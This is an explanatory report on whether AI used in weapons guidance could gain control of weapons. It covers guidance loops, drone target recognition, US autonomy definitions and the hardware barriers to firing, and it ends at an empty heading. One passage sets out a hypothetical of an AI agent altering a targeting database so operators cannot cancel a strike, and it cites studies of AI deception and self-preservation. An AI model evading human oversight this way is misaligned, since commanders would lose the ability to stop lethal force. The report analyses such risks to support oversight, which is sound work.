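# Whether AI in weapons guidance could gain access to or control of weapons

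## What the question asks

A guided weapon is a missile, bomb or drone that corrects its course on the way to its target. Guidance is the process of measuring where the weapon is relative to the target and computing how it should steer. The German V-2 rocket of the Second World War, an early and simple example, used onboard gyroscopes and accelerometers to stay on a path its crew had set before launch. Some newer weapons also carry a guidance model, a trained AI model that runs inside the weapon and helps it recognise, follow or steer towards a target.

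Some people worry that AI in weapons guidance could go beyond its role and take control of weapons. This worry is hard to judge as stated, because "AI", "weapon" and "control" can each mean several things. For example, the recognition software in a missile and a language model at a headquarters are both called AI, but they run on different machines, produce different outputs and connect to different equipment.

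### A strike from detection to detonation

Suppose a warship fires a missile at an enemy frigate beyond the horizon. A patrol drone's radar picks up an echo. Software does nearly all the work at this stage, filtering out clutter from the waves and putting the remaining contacts on a screen.

The next step is identification. Automatic target recognition (software that labels objects in sensor data as a type of target) may output the label "frigate" with a score. An analyst then compares the label with other information, such as the positions of friendly and merchant ships. Software for this step is under active development. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of more than 300 Pentagon AI projects, and that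 the uses included automatic identification of targets.

Release authority is the right to order a weapon to fire. The commander who holds it weighs the law, her orders and the risk to bystanders, such as a merchant ship ten kilometres away. A force can also delegate this authority to software. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the US military, in its revised targeting doctrine of April 2026, describes its current practice as one in which "a human initiates actions" and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

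At launch, the crew loads the frigate's position into the missile and an operator gives the command to fire. Software then controls most of what the missile does. The missile steers by its own instruments, and the launching ship may send it an updated position over a data link, a connection that carries data to or from a weapon. On some weapons, an operator can also use the link to call off the attack. Near the frigate, the missile switches on its seeker, the sensor and processing that find and follow the target. A guidance model, if the missile has one, matters most at this stage. A safe-and-arm device keeps the warhead from detonating until the flight has met set physical conditions. The device then lets the warhead arm, and a fuze sets it off at the target, with no person acting in those last moments.

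*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts three to six people behind a single first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies by watching its camera: the pilot, a sensor operator, a payload engineer and a commander who decides whether to strike. The pilot normally steers until impact. If jamming cuts the link, the drone is lost unless software can finish the flight. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their paths after losing the signal, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

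### Weapon, platform and command network

The strike on the frigate involved three layers of equipment. The missile was the weapon, and the warship that carried and launched it was the platform. An aircraft or a truck-mounted launcher can also be a platform. The command network, which sits above both, is the set of linked computers that forces use to share sensor data, choose targets and send orders to weapons.

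Ukraine's Delta software is a working example of that top layer. It began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew up for soldiers in Donbas. According to CSIS, it now takes in drone video, commercial satellite images, data from acoustic sensors and reports from civilians, and helps Ukraine's forces keep track of their roughly 400 types of drone. CSIS argues that the decision about what to strike is moving out of the drone and into software like this.

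Where an AI runs determines which systems it could reach. Software inside a missile steers that one missile, while software in the command network may exchange messages with hundreds of platforms. Whether any of those messages can make a weapon fire depends on how the receiving platform handles them.

### Four things called AI

The oldest of the four is fixed image matching. A camera in a cruise missile photographs the ground, and a computer compares the picture with scenes stored before the flight. The offset between them shows how far the missile has strayed. Engineers wrote the rule for the comparison, and the software learns nothing. The method is said to be brittle, because the match can fail if an earlier missile has knocked down a prominent building in the stored scene. Many engineers would not call this AI, though people often do in public discussion.

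Engineers train a recognition network by feeding it many labelled images and adjusting its internal numbers, or weights, until its output agrees with the labels. In use, it receives an image and returns only labels, positions and scores. These may be wrong, sometimes badly, but either way some other part of the weapon has to turn them into movement.

A control policy learned by trial and error moves a weapon by turning measurements, such as the weapon's speed and the angle to the target, into commands for the fins or motors. In this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, a program runs the policy through many simulated flights, scores each one, for example by how closely it passed the target, and makes the commands that led to good scores more likely. The policy can learn tricks that score well but that its designers never wanted. However, it can act only through the commands that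 its designers connected to its output.

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing actions and using software tools. Current agents are built on language models. An agent of this kind receives a goal in words, drafts a plan, runs a program such as a database search, reads the result and decides what to try next. Nobody has to list its possible sequences of actions beforehand, which explains much of both its appeal and the worry about it. The company Scale AI uses the phrase "agentic warfare" for agents that plan, test and carry out military actions in several steps. According to NDTV, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said in June 2026 that his department was building a network of AI agents to give commanders faster access to information, with human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision.

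The two kinds of AI that can serve as guidance models are recognition networks and learned control policies. An agent fits better in the command network, where it has databases to search and tools to run.

### Access, control and autonomy

Access is the ability to read from a system or to send it inputs that it accepts. Control is the ability to decide whether, when and at what a weapon fires, and to stop others from reversing that decision. Autonomy is the ability to carry out a task without further human input once someone has started it. In everyday talk about AI and weapons, people confuse these abilities, but each can exist without the other two.

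A test computer that reads a stored missile's fault log has access to the missile. It cannot fire the missile, and it does nothing until a technician presses a key.

The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, is an example of autonomy. It finds enemy radars by their emissions and destroys them, and it needs no further instruction once in the air. But people decide whether and when to launch it, its software has no access to any other weapon, and it cannot stop its owners from deciding not to launch another Harpy.

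Control without access or autonomy is the unusual case. A commander who telephones her orders to a launcher crew controls the missiles but has no electronic access to them. If a scheduling program replaced her by printing a list of targets, and a standing order required the crew to fire at everything on the list and forbade anyone to overrule it, that order would give the program control of the missiles. The program would have no connection to them, and they would not need to be autonomous, since a person would enter each target and fire each missile.

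*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, a commander loses some control whenever jamming sends her missile into the sea, even if nobody else gains any. This is a reasonable account of what people want from their machines, and it covers harms that the narrower meaning misses. But saying that AI could take control of weapons means that the AI could end up making the decision, so the narrower meaning applies here.

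Most weapon failures involve no such transfer. If the merchant ship drifts into the seeker's view and the missile hits it, US policy calls this an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against something that commanders or operators did not mean to target. It may kill as many people as a deliberate takeover, but it has different causes and remedies.

### What the United States counts as an autonomous weapon

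English-language debate most often uses the definitions in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". This category includes operator-supervised systems, which let an operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

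Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends largely on the words "specific target group", which cover a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. A fire-and-forget missile, which needs no help after launch, still counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on. The missile in the example is semi-autonomous because the commander picked that particular frigate. If she had sent the same missile, with the same software, into a stretch of sea to hit any frigate of that class, it would be autonomous under the directive's wording. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a swarm of drones sets out after a tank formation that has scattered by the time they arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the individual tanks.

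Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on how it is used as well as how it is built. The Altius, a drone made by the US defence company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target, which would make the drone semi-autonomous in use. Descriptions of the Russian V2U drone are inconsistent. Ukrainian intelligence calls it autonomous, and CSIS calls it fully autonomous in one passage but says in another that nobody has yet fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy.

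The definition of an autonomous weapon system does not mention AI. The Harpy, which uses technology from the early 1990s, arguably meets it, while a missile with an advanced recognition network may not. Lawfare, a website on national security law, credits the 2023 revision with a clear distinction between AI and autonomy that the 2012 version lacked. The current text also drops "human" from the 2012 phrase "a human operator", as FAS (the Federation of American Scientists) quoted it at the time, but its glossary defines an operator as a person.

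The definitions fit command software poorly. The U.S. Department of Defense excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems from the directive, so it is unclear whether the directive covers an agent that picks targets and passes them to a launcher. CSIS wants the definition to cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is the software that commands one. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. No replacement seems to have appeared in the news by the start of December 2026, so this report uses the 2023 wording.

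### Two ways to lose control

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from the International AI Safety Report, a review by an international group of experts. One category is active loss of control, in which an AI system evades or opposes human oversight, whether or not its designers intended it to. For example, an agent could alter a targeting database to keep operators from cancelling a strike.

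In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI because rivals are doing so or because they trust the results. The decisions then become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee in practice. A commander who approves hundreds of machine-generated targets a day, with seconds for each, may hold release authority only on paper, even though the AI has never disobeyed her.

Evidence about one kind of loss of control is of little use in judging the other. For instance, Uuk and colleagues review experiments on deception, self-preservation and similar behaviour in AI systems, but exclude passive loss of control from their study.

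### Three questions

The original worry comes apart into three questions, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Could the guidance model act by itself? It would have to fire a weapon that nobody had ordered to fire, turn it on a target that nobody had chosen, or block an order to stop, and do so with the outputs it has. That is a question of active loss of control, and mostly of engineering: which signals the model produces, and what the rest of the weapon does with them.

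2. Could a more capable AI reach weapons through networks? The likely candidate is an agent, inside the command network or outside it, and it need have nothing to do with guidance. It would need access to a platform or a weapon, and then a way to issue a command that the equipment accepts as genuine. A human intruder faces the same obstacles, so what is known about the security of weapons against hackers bears on this question too.

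3. Could people delegate the decision to fire? This requires no malfunction and no break-in. The authors of the US targeting doctrine of April 2026 already write that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", in the passage that NDTV quote. What matters here is military pressure, law and habit, and the loss of control, if it comes, is passive.

The questions overlap when a military force connects an agent to a launcher and gives it release authority. The agent then has a legitimate route through the barriers the launcher's engineers built, which it would otherwise have to break through, and any fault in its goals or judgment can affect the launcher by the same route.

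## What AI does in a guided weapon

Engineers built weapons that steered themselves decades before anyone trained a neural network to recognise a tank. In most weapons that use an AI model for guidance, the model does one job within that older design, and sensors, fixed calculations and fins do the rest. How much the model can affect depends on that job.

### The guidance loop

A missile aimed at a fixed point can use inertial navigation. Its instruments measure every acceleration and rotation, and a computer adds these up to calculate the missile's position. A missile aimed at a moving target needs homing guidance, in which a seeker on the missile keeps measuring the target during flight. *Guest Editor's Introduction* (Palumbo, 2010), an overview in the technical journal of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes the standard design as a feedback loop.

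The loop starts with the seeker. A passive seeker only receives energy, such as heat from an engine, and can measure the target's direction but not easily its distance. An active seeker sends out its own radar signal and receives the echo. In a semi-active system, a radar or laser outside the missile, often on the launching ship or aircraft, points a beam at the target, and the missile follows the reflection. Palumbo notes that whoever points that beam is largely responsible for choosing the target.

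Seeker measurements are noisy, so the next stage estimates where the target is and how it is moving. A program called a guidance filter uses its last estimate to predict where the target should be now and compares that prediction with the new measurement. It then corrects the estimate by a fraction of the difference, using a smaller fraction when the sensor is noisier.

A formula called the guidance law turns this estimate into a steering command, usually an acceleration in some direction. The autopilot calculates how far to move the fins to produce that acceleration without making the missile unstable. The fins move, the missile turns, and the seeker's view changes slightly. This loop repeats many times a second until the missile hits or passes the target.

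On a longer flight, like the one towards the frigate, the missile may home only near the end. According to Palumbo, homing can begin anywhere from tens of seconds to a few seconds before impact. Before launch, the target is chosen, and a weapon control system outside the missile determines whether it can be engaged and computes how to launch the missile. The loop takes over only after launch.

### Proportional navigation

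Sailors have long known that if another ship stays at the same compass bearing while it gets closer, the two ships will collide. Proportional navigation, one of the oldest and most common guidance laws, makes a missile bring about that situation on purpose. The line of sight is the imaginary line from missile to target. If it rotates, the missile is not on a collision course, and it has to turn in the direction of the rotation:

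commanded acceleration = constant × closing speed × rotation rate of the line of sight

The constant has no units and usually lies between 3 and 5. A larger constant makes the missile correct its course harder and earlier.

Suppose a missile is 3 kilometres from its target and closing at 300 metres per second, while the line of sight rotates at 0.02 radians per second, or a little over one degree per second. If neither changed course, the missile would miss by about 600 metres. With a constant of 4, the guidance law commands an acceleration of 4 × 300 m/s × 0.02 rad/s = 24 m/s², about 2.4 times that of a falling object (2.4 g). As the missile turns, the line of sight rotates more slowly. At 0.01 radians per second, the commanded acceleration is 12 m/s². Once the rotation stops, the missile flies straight to the point where it will meet the target.

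The formula does not depend on what the target is, so a bomber and an airliner that move in the same way produce the same command. It also needs very little computing. Early versions of the American Sidewinder, a heat-seeking air-to-air missile of the 1950s, carried out roughly this rule with a spinning mirror and simple electronics. The voltage that kept the mirror pointed at the hot engine was also amplified to drive the fins.

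### Homing and matching before machine learning

In 1943 Germany and the United States both began using torpedoes that steered towards the sound of propellers. These torpedoes had no AI and could not distinguish one vessel's propellers from another's, so a torpedo could hit the submarine that had fired it. To avoid this, German submarine crews had standing orders to dive and stay quiet after firing.

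Later seekers used other simple cues. Some versions of the Maverick, an American air-to-ground missile, show the pilot a television picture. The pilot points the missile at an object, and the electronics find the nearby spot where light and dark contrast most sharply and keep it at the same place in the picture. They track the spot the same way whether it is the edge of a tank's turret or the edge of a shadow.

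Cruise missiles fly for so long that the small errors of inertial navigation add up, and the missile can drift well off course. Terrain contour matching corrects this drift by comparing the ground with a stored map. A radar altimeter measures the missile's height above the ground at intervals, which gives a profile of the terrain's rises and falls. The computer looks for the same profile on the map and takes that place as the missile's position. In an American version from the 1950s, the map was a roll of 35 mm film that another aircraft had recorded by flying the route beforehand.

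Terrain matching could bring a missile within tens or hundreds of metres of its target, which was accurate enough for a nuclear warhead but not for a conventional one. Later versions of the American Tomahawk cruise missile therefore added image matching near the end of the flight, in which the missile compared camera pictures with stored scenes that planners had prepared from satellite images. The United States used image matching in the 1991 Gulf War.

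With both kinds of matching, the missile calculates its own position as it flies to a location that people have already chosen. If the target is a lorry that left an hour ago, the missile will hit the empty parking space.

Fire-and-forget weapons also came before machine learning. A crew could launch an anti-ship missile with its own radar towards a group of ships, and the missile would home on an echo without further help. The NLAW, a shoulder-fired anti-tank missile, doesn't even have a seeker, and it gets no instructions after launch. Before firing, the soldier follows the tank in the sight for a few seconds while the missile calculates how fast the tank is crossing. The missile then flies to where the tank should be.

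### What trained networks add

These older methods respond to heat, noise, contrast, echoes or the shape of the ground, whereas a recognition network responds to learned patterns in an image and can therefore tell apart objects that are equally hot or bright. CSIS's March 2025 study *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* divides automatic target recognition into three steps. The software detects an object, classifies it as, say, a truck or a person, and then tracks it from one image to the next. The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

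Ukrainian companies mostly train small models for narrow tasks, because these run on cheap chips inside a drone. They often start from existing models. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that Ukraine retrained publicly available models on its own footage from the front. Engineers do this retraining on the ground and load the new version for later flights, and a drone destroyed in a strike can't bring back anything it learned.

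In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, military analyst Oleksii Hetman says that the AI in a drone compares the camera's picture with examples loaded beforehand and adjusts the engines or control surfaces to fly at the object that matches. He says it does not understand the situation the way an operator does.

#### Errors and decoys

How often a recognition network labels the wrong object as a target depends on the network and on what is in view. Suppose a network flags 95 percent of military trucks and 5 percent of all other vehicles. If a drone with this network flies over a road carrying 990 civilian vehicles and ten military trucks, it will flag nine or ten of the trucks and about fifty civilian vehicles, so most of the vehicles it flags will be civilian. Over a road that only the army uses, the same network would make few such mistakes. The people who choose where to send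 the drone therefore affect how many civilians it endangers.

The evidence is mixed on how well AI identifies decoys. CSIS says that trained models can pick up small differences that people miss, and so identify decoys and camouflaged equipment. But the same study lists decoys and camouflage among the main obstacles to target recognition and says that they confuse both algorithms and operators. According to CSIS, both armies keep changing their methods of deception, and engineers have to retrain the models in response. A model that could tell real tanks from earlier decoys may fail on newer ones. CSIS gives no error rates comparing people with software, so the claim that software does better rests mainly on what developers and users told the interviewer.

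#### Navigation without satellites

Jamming can deprive a drone of satellite navigation, and its inertial instruments drift. Some Ukrainian long-range drones compensate by comparing camera images with satellite pictures and terrain data loaded before take-off. Image matching is an old technique, but a trained model can recognise a place from a wider range of views than a fixed comparison can. Another technique, visual odometry, uses the shift of the ground between successive camera images to estimate how far the drone has moved.

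A drone can have better navigation and still not choose its own target. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone, reportedly accounted for up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. CSIS says it flew parts of its route by itself while an operator mainly handled the final approach. Before a mission, one operator received a plan of 15 to 20 pages that described the target and the flight minute by minute.

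#### Holding a lock after the link is lost

The most common use of AI on small drones is terminal guidance. The radio link to a first-person-view drone often fails in the last few hundred metres, because of jamming or because a hill blocks the signal, and a terminal-guidance module then steers the drone the rest of the way. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* describes the module as an add-on that sometimes consists of just a camera and a chip.

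With VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems, the pilot enters a PIN before the mission to enable the targeting function, then flies to the area and searches for a target. Once the pilot finds one and switches on the lock, the software steers the drone into it. The pilot can still make small corrections if the link works. A module from another company, The Fourth Law, draws a red square around the target after the pilot flips a switch. One algorithm then follows the target and another flies the drone, while a neural network only redraws the target's outline as the target moves.

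The software may still influence what the drone hits. Telegraph India's *‘No way without AI’* cites a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex, who said his system had been trained on motorcycles, cars and other objects. He said that if he marks a point some distance from a car, the system adjusts to the car. This makes the drone easier to use, but if the pilot marks a spot between two vehicles, the software may determine which one the drone follows.

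### Weapons in service

The Norwegian company Kongsberg makes a real missile like the one in the frigate example. This missile, the Naval Strike Missile, has been in service with Norway's navy since 2012. It has an infrared camera, and Kongsberg advertises software that recognises the intended type of ship. The American LRASM, which US bombers have carried since 2018, also uses its own sensors to pick the intended ship out of a group. The Naval Strike Missile was designed before deep neural networks spread through image recognition after 2012, so a missile doesn't need one to recognise a ship. The makers publish little about how either missile's software works now.

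A loitering munition is a drone that flies around an area until it or its operator finds a target, then dives into it. In the second half of 2023, Russia's Lancet-3 received machine vision, software that memorises the image of a target and follows it. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. Western experts questioned at the time whether the drone could recognise objects reliably.

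*Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) reports that experts told the BBC Ukraine's Hornet drone can find and track targets by itself after a crew launches it towards a chosen area. Nick Brown of Janes, a defence intelligence company, said that its developers had trained it on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment, and that Ukraine could send hundreds of these drones towards a rough area more than 100 miles away. If the software selects the individual target and nobody confirms it, a Hornet on such a flight would be an autonomous weapon system under the US definition, even though people choose the area and launch the drone.

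Russia has similar weapons. The Institute for the Study of War cites an observer who reported in May 2025 that Russian drones flying in groups of up to six detect, classify and select targets without an operator authorising the strike. The institute also reports that Russia has started serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target after an operator has chosen it. Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone* reports that a Ukrainian air force colonel said in October 2026 that Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 drones carry machine vision. He added that the extent of Russia's use of AI is hard to assess.

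That caution is sensible, since people on both sides of the front call many things AI. In Kyiv Post's *Russian AI Drone Swarm* (January 2025), Ukraine's ambassador to the EU says that upgraded Russian Shahed drones can recognise something like a power station while offline. The same article reports that an unnamed Ukrainian military official thought the upgrade was more conventional.

### Hit rates with and without the module

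The most often quoted figures come from CSIS. According to its summary, autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage their target from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent.

The lower figure has some support from frontline drone operators, who told CSIS that missions with small, cheap drones typically succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time and that even very skilled pilots usually reach only 30 to 50 percent. These are estimates from interviews, but they come from several operators with no obvious reason to understate their success.

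The higher figure is less well supported, because the summary does not say who measured it, on how many flights or with which module. It also does not say whether the count starts at launch or when the software locks on to the target. Many drones fail before they get near a target, and a module that only takes over at the end cannot prevent those failures. A count that starts at lock-on leaves them out, so the success rate will look much higher.

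The summary also says that a drone with autonomous navigation is three to four times more likely to succeed. This fits the two ranges only if the starting rate was about 20 percent; from 10 percent, the increase would be seven- or eightfold. The summary's claim that one or two drones now do the work of eight or nine agrees with the ranges but may have been derived from them.

Skilled pilots may gain less than beginners, because someone who already hits the target half the time cannot improve fourfold. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in half an hour to a day. Much of the benefit may be that an average soldier can now do what only a few pilots could do before.

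A drone strike counted as a success can also leave a tank repairable. CSIS says that the guidance of the time was good enough to hit a tank or a trench, but not to hit a chosen weak point.

After almost two years of testing, one Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw" and worked poorly on small front-line drones, the Institute for the Study of War reports. He said it lost moving targets and the cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. CSIS had written two months earlier that recognition worked at about a kilometre on average in combat. Products, targets and weather differ, and companies with a working product are keener to talk about it, which might explain part of the gap.

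#### The trial of September 2026

Better evidence came in September 2026, when Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, its defence innovation agency, ran the same test on modules from seven companies. According to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* (2026), each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

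The result shows that several companies can now do what the manufacturer found so difficult sixteen months earlier, but it is weaker evidence of the hit rate. A module that hits half the time has an even chance of passing this test, and one that hits three times in four passes about 84 percent of the time. Six passes out of seven is therefore consistent with a hit rate of about three in four, which matches the CSIS figure, but with so few attempts the true rate could easily be 60 or 90 percent. The published conditions don't mention jamming or decoys, and no pilots flew the same course by hand for comparison.

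In a proper comparison, the same crews would fly drones with and without the module on the same kind of mission and count every launch. Ukraine records its drone strikes in enough detail that it could probably make this comparison, but it has not published such a count.

### How common these systems are

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it was making a year. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither Ukraine nor Russia was using such drones at scale. Both armies were putting more effort into drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Jamming does not affect these drones, and they need no new software.

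This had changed by the autumn of 2026. LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) reports that Ukraine's forces use more than 70 systems with AI and machine vision to hit targets, and that more than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI drones. The technology has also spread to air defence. РБК-Украина's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026) describes interceptor drones that fly the rest of the way to an incoming Shahed by themselves after the operator has locked on to it.

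The defence ministry said in September that hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, but it did not give the starting number. UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck more* (2026) lists the ministry's monthly totals for all drone hits, which rose from about 105,800 in January to 252,460 in August, or 2.4 times. If the ministry counted both in the same way, the share of hits that used AI guidance grew about fourfold. A share of 1 percent in January, for example, would have become roughly 4 percent by August. Human pilots could therefore still make almost all the hits despite the tenfold rise, but nobody outside the ministry can tell what the actual share is.

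Reports from December 2026 describe Russia using more drones with AI. According to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, said that Russia was using Molniya drones with AI against Zaporizhzhia and Geran drones with AI against Kyiv, and that target recognition still made many errors. OBOZ.UA's *Росія все частіше застосовує проти України ударні дрони з ШІ* reports his assessment that some of these drones operate fully autonomously and others combine remote and automatic control. Lee also said that the systems produce many false positives and that nobody should use them without a human involved, because of the danger to civilians.

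Ukraine's ministry says that a person makes the decision to use force. This is clear when a pilot using a terminal-guidance module picks out a vehicle on the screen. But when a Hornet flies a hundred miles to search a road, the ministry's statement may mean only that a person chose which road to search.

### Inputs and outputs

The table lists the main kinds of guidance software, including fixed calculations for comparison. It also includes a learned control policy because engineers could use one in place of the guidance law and autopilot, although none of the fielded drones described here is known to steer with one.

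The entries describe usual designs, but a designer can connect an output to something else. In early 2025, The Fourth Law was testing, in a laboratory, software that would choose when a drone drops a bomb. In that design, the software's output reaches the release mechanism, so an error could drop the bomb in the wrong place.

| Software | What goes in | What comes out | What it can affect | What it has no output for |
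|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain or image matching by a fixed rule | Height readings or a camera picture, and a stored map or scene | A corrected position | The route, and where the weapon lands | Launching; choosing another target |
| Trained visual navigation | Camera images, motion measurements, stored maps | An estimated position | The route; a bad estimate can bring the weapon to the wrong place | Launching; choosing another target |
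| Recognition network | A camera, infrared or radar image | Labels, positions in the image, scores | What the operator sees, or which object other software follows | Launching; moving the fins directly |
| Target tracker | Successive images, and the object that the pilot marked | The object's position in each new image | The last part of the flight; the lock can slip to another object | Launching; starting an attack before the pilot switches it on |
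| Search-and-select software, as on the Hornet | Images, a search area, learned target types | One object to steer towards | Which object within the drone's reach it hits, including a wrong one | Launching; directing other weapons |
| Guidance law and autopilot | The estimated motion of the target and the weapon | Fin or motor commands | The flight path | Launching; judging what the target is |
| Learned control policy | Measurements such as speed and the angle to the target | Fin or motor commands | The flight path, including manoeuvres that its designers did not expect | Launching; judging what the target is |

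## What makes a weapon fire

Steering a weapon and firing it are separate functions, and most missiles have separate equipment for each. Before launch, someone has to give an order and set a switch, and a signal has to release the missile. The guidance loop starts after launch and controls only the fins. Another device keeps the warhead locked until it detects that the missile is in flight.

Suppose a headquarters sends a fighter pilot to destroy a radar mounted on a lorry. The pilot's missile has a guidance model trained to recognise that kind of lorry. Five barriers keep the missile from exploding, and software can affect some of them much more than others.

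### Release authority

The first barrier is permission. A commander orders the attack, or allows the pilot to attack under set rules, and the pilot may still have to confirm what is on the ground. No hardware enforces this, so a pilot who ignores the rules can still fire, but may face a court martial later.

The guidance model can't give permission, but it may influence the person who does. If the missile's camera picture appears in the cockpit before launch and the model has drawn a box around the wrong lorry, the pilot may take that lorry for the target. Software at headquarters has more influence, because it may have put the lorry on the target list. If a force lets software give the order, this barrier is no more reliable than that software.

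### The enabling switch

Next, the pilot turns on the master arm switch. In a simple design, the release circuits have no power until then. The rack that holds the weapon can have its own safeguard. *MIL-STD-2088B*, a US standard for these racks, describes a safety interlock that moves between a safe and an armed position. Arming the interlock must not open the latches or supply the power for release. The interlock must also be able to return to safe if the rack loses power or the crew no longer intends to release the weapon.

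The guidance model normally has no connection to any of this. Whether other software can affect the switch depends on the wiring. If the switch physically breaks the circuit, no program can close the circuit. If a computer reads the switch and then turns on the power, an error in that computer can turn on the power while the switch is off. On a remotely piloted aircraft, the switch is in a control station, perhaps thousands of kilometres away, and its position must reach the aircraft as data, so there is always software between the switch and the weapon.

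### The release signal

Many Western aircraft connect to their weapons through a plug that follows the US standard MIL-STD-1760. The plug has a data connection and several separate wires, one of which carries a signal called release consent. Some commands, such as an order to arm the warhead, are dangerous at the wrong moment. According to Tonex, a company that trains engineers, the consent signal ensures that a weapon accepts such commands only with authorisation.

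On the data connection, the aircraft always controls the exchange and the weapon only responds, according to Holt Integrated Circuits' *Chapter 6. MIL-STD-1760*, a chip maker's tutorial. The missile can therefore report a fault or a lock, but it can't order the aircraft to release it. A pilot waiting for a lock may still fire if the missile falsely reports one.

Holt also describes a checksum, a number calculated from the contents of a message. The weapon recalculates this number before it carries out a critical command. This catches messages garbled by electrical noise, but it doesn't catch a wrong command sent by a computer, because the computer will calculate a correct checksum for that command too.

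The main risk is the computer that manages the aircraft's weapons, which sends release messages and, in some designs, may also switch the consent signal. A fault or an intruder in that computer could come closer to firing the missile than anything inside the missile could, although a hard-wired master arm switch would still be an obstacle.

### The launch

A bomb falls when the rack opens. A missile leaves when the rack ejects it or when its motor ignites on the rail. A separate US safety standard, *Munition Rocket and Missile Motor Ignition System Design, Safety Criteria for* (2002), covers the devices that arm and fire a munition's propulsion. In the usual design, the aircraft's software reaches the igniter through the release signal, but the guidance model has no output that reaches it.

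A rocket can also launch without any software. On 29 July 1967, on the aircraft carrier USS Forrestal, an electrical surge fired a Zuni rocket from a parked fighter. Sailors had connected the rocket's firing circuit earlier than the rules allowed, and its safety pin did not stop the launch. The rocket crossed the deck and tore open another aircraft's fuel tank. Its warhead reportedly did not explode, because it had not armed, but the resulting fire and the bombs it set off killed 134 people.

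### The safe-and-arm device

The last safeguard is inside the missile itself, in the fuze. *MIL-HDBK-757, Military Handbook* (1994) lists three jobs for a fuze: keeping the munition safe, arming it once the fuze senses the conditions of actual use, and firing it at the right point. The safe-and-arm device does the first two. In older designs, it holds a solid barrier between a small, sensitive explosive and the main charge. Many newer designs have no such barrier and instead withhold the electrical energy that would start the explosion.

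The main US standard for fuze safety is MIL-STD-1316. *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems* (Ostar-Exel and Picinic, 2026) lists revision F, from August 2017, as the published version and says that work on its successor has started. NATO's counterpart, STANAG 4187, dates from June 2022. An American working group helps write both standards.

*New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012) describes a draft revision of the fuze safety standard. Janow chaired the US Army's Fuze Safety Review Board, which must certify a fuze before the Army can field it. Under the draft, a fuze may arm only after a sequence of actions triggered by sensing physical conditions during and after launch, such as strong acceleration or the flow of air past the weapon. At least two of the safety features must be independent of each other, and the parts that control them must be isolated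 from the munition's other functions, including guidance.

#### Why the safety features must be independent

Suppose a fuze has two locks, and each fails once in 1,000 cases. If the failures are independent, both locks fail together once in a million cases. But if a fire opens both locks at once in one of every 10,000 cases, the fuze is about a hundred times more dangerous.

*An Overview Of The U.S. Army Fuze Safety Review Board*, an earlier talk by Janow, gives the board's test of independence. The failure or subversion of one feature must not affect the others, and the features must sense different physical conditions. Velocity and acceleration do not count as different, presumably because the same push produces both.

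The board also prefers physical conditions to what it calls events, such as a cable disconnecting, the fins unfolding or a "good guidance" signal. The munition's own equipment or its handlers can cause an event on the ground by mistake, whereas a missile in a storage rack is very unlikely to undergo several seconds of launch acceleration. However, an earlier edition of the standard let a launch signal count as one of the two conditions if it irreversibly committed the munition to launch. Even then, at least one safety feature had to depend on something sensed after the munition began to move or after launch.

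#### What the guidance computer may do

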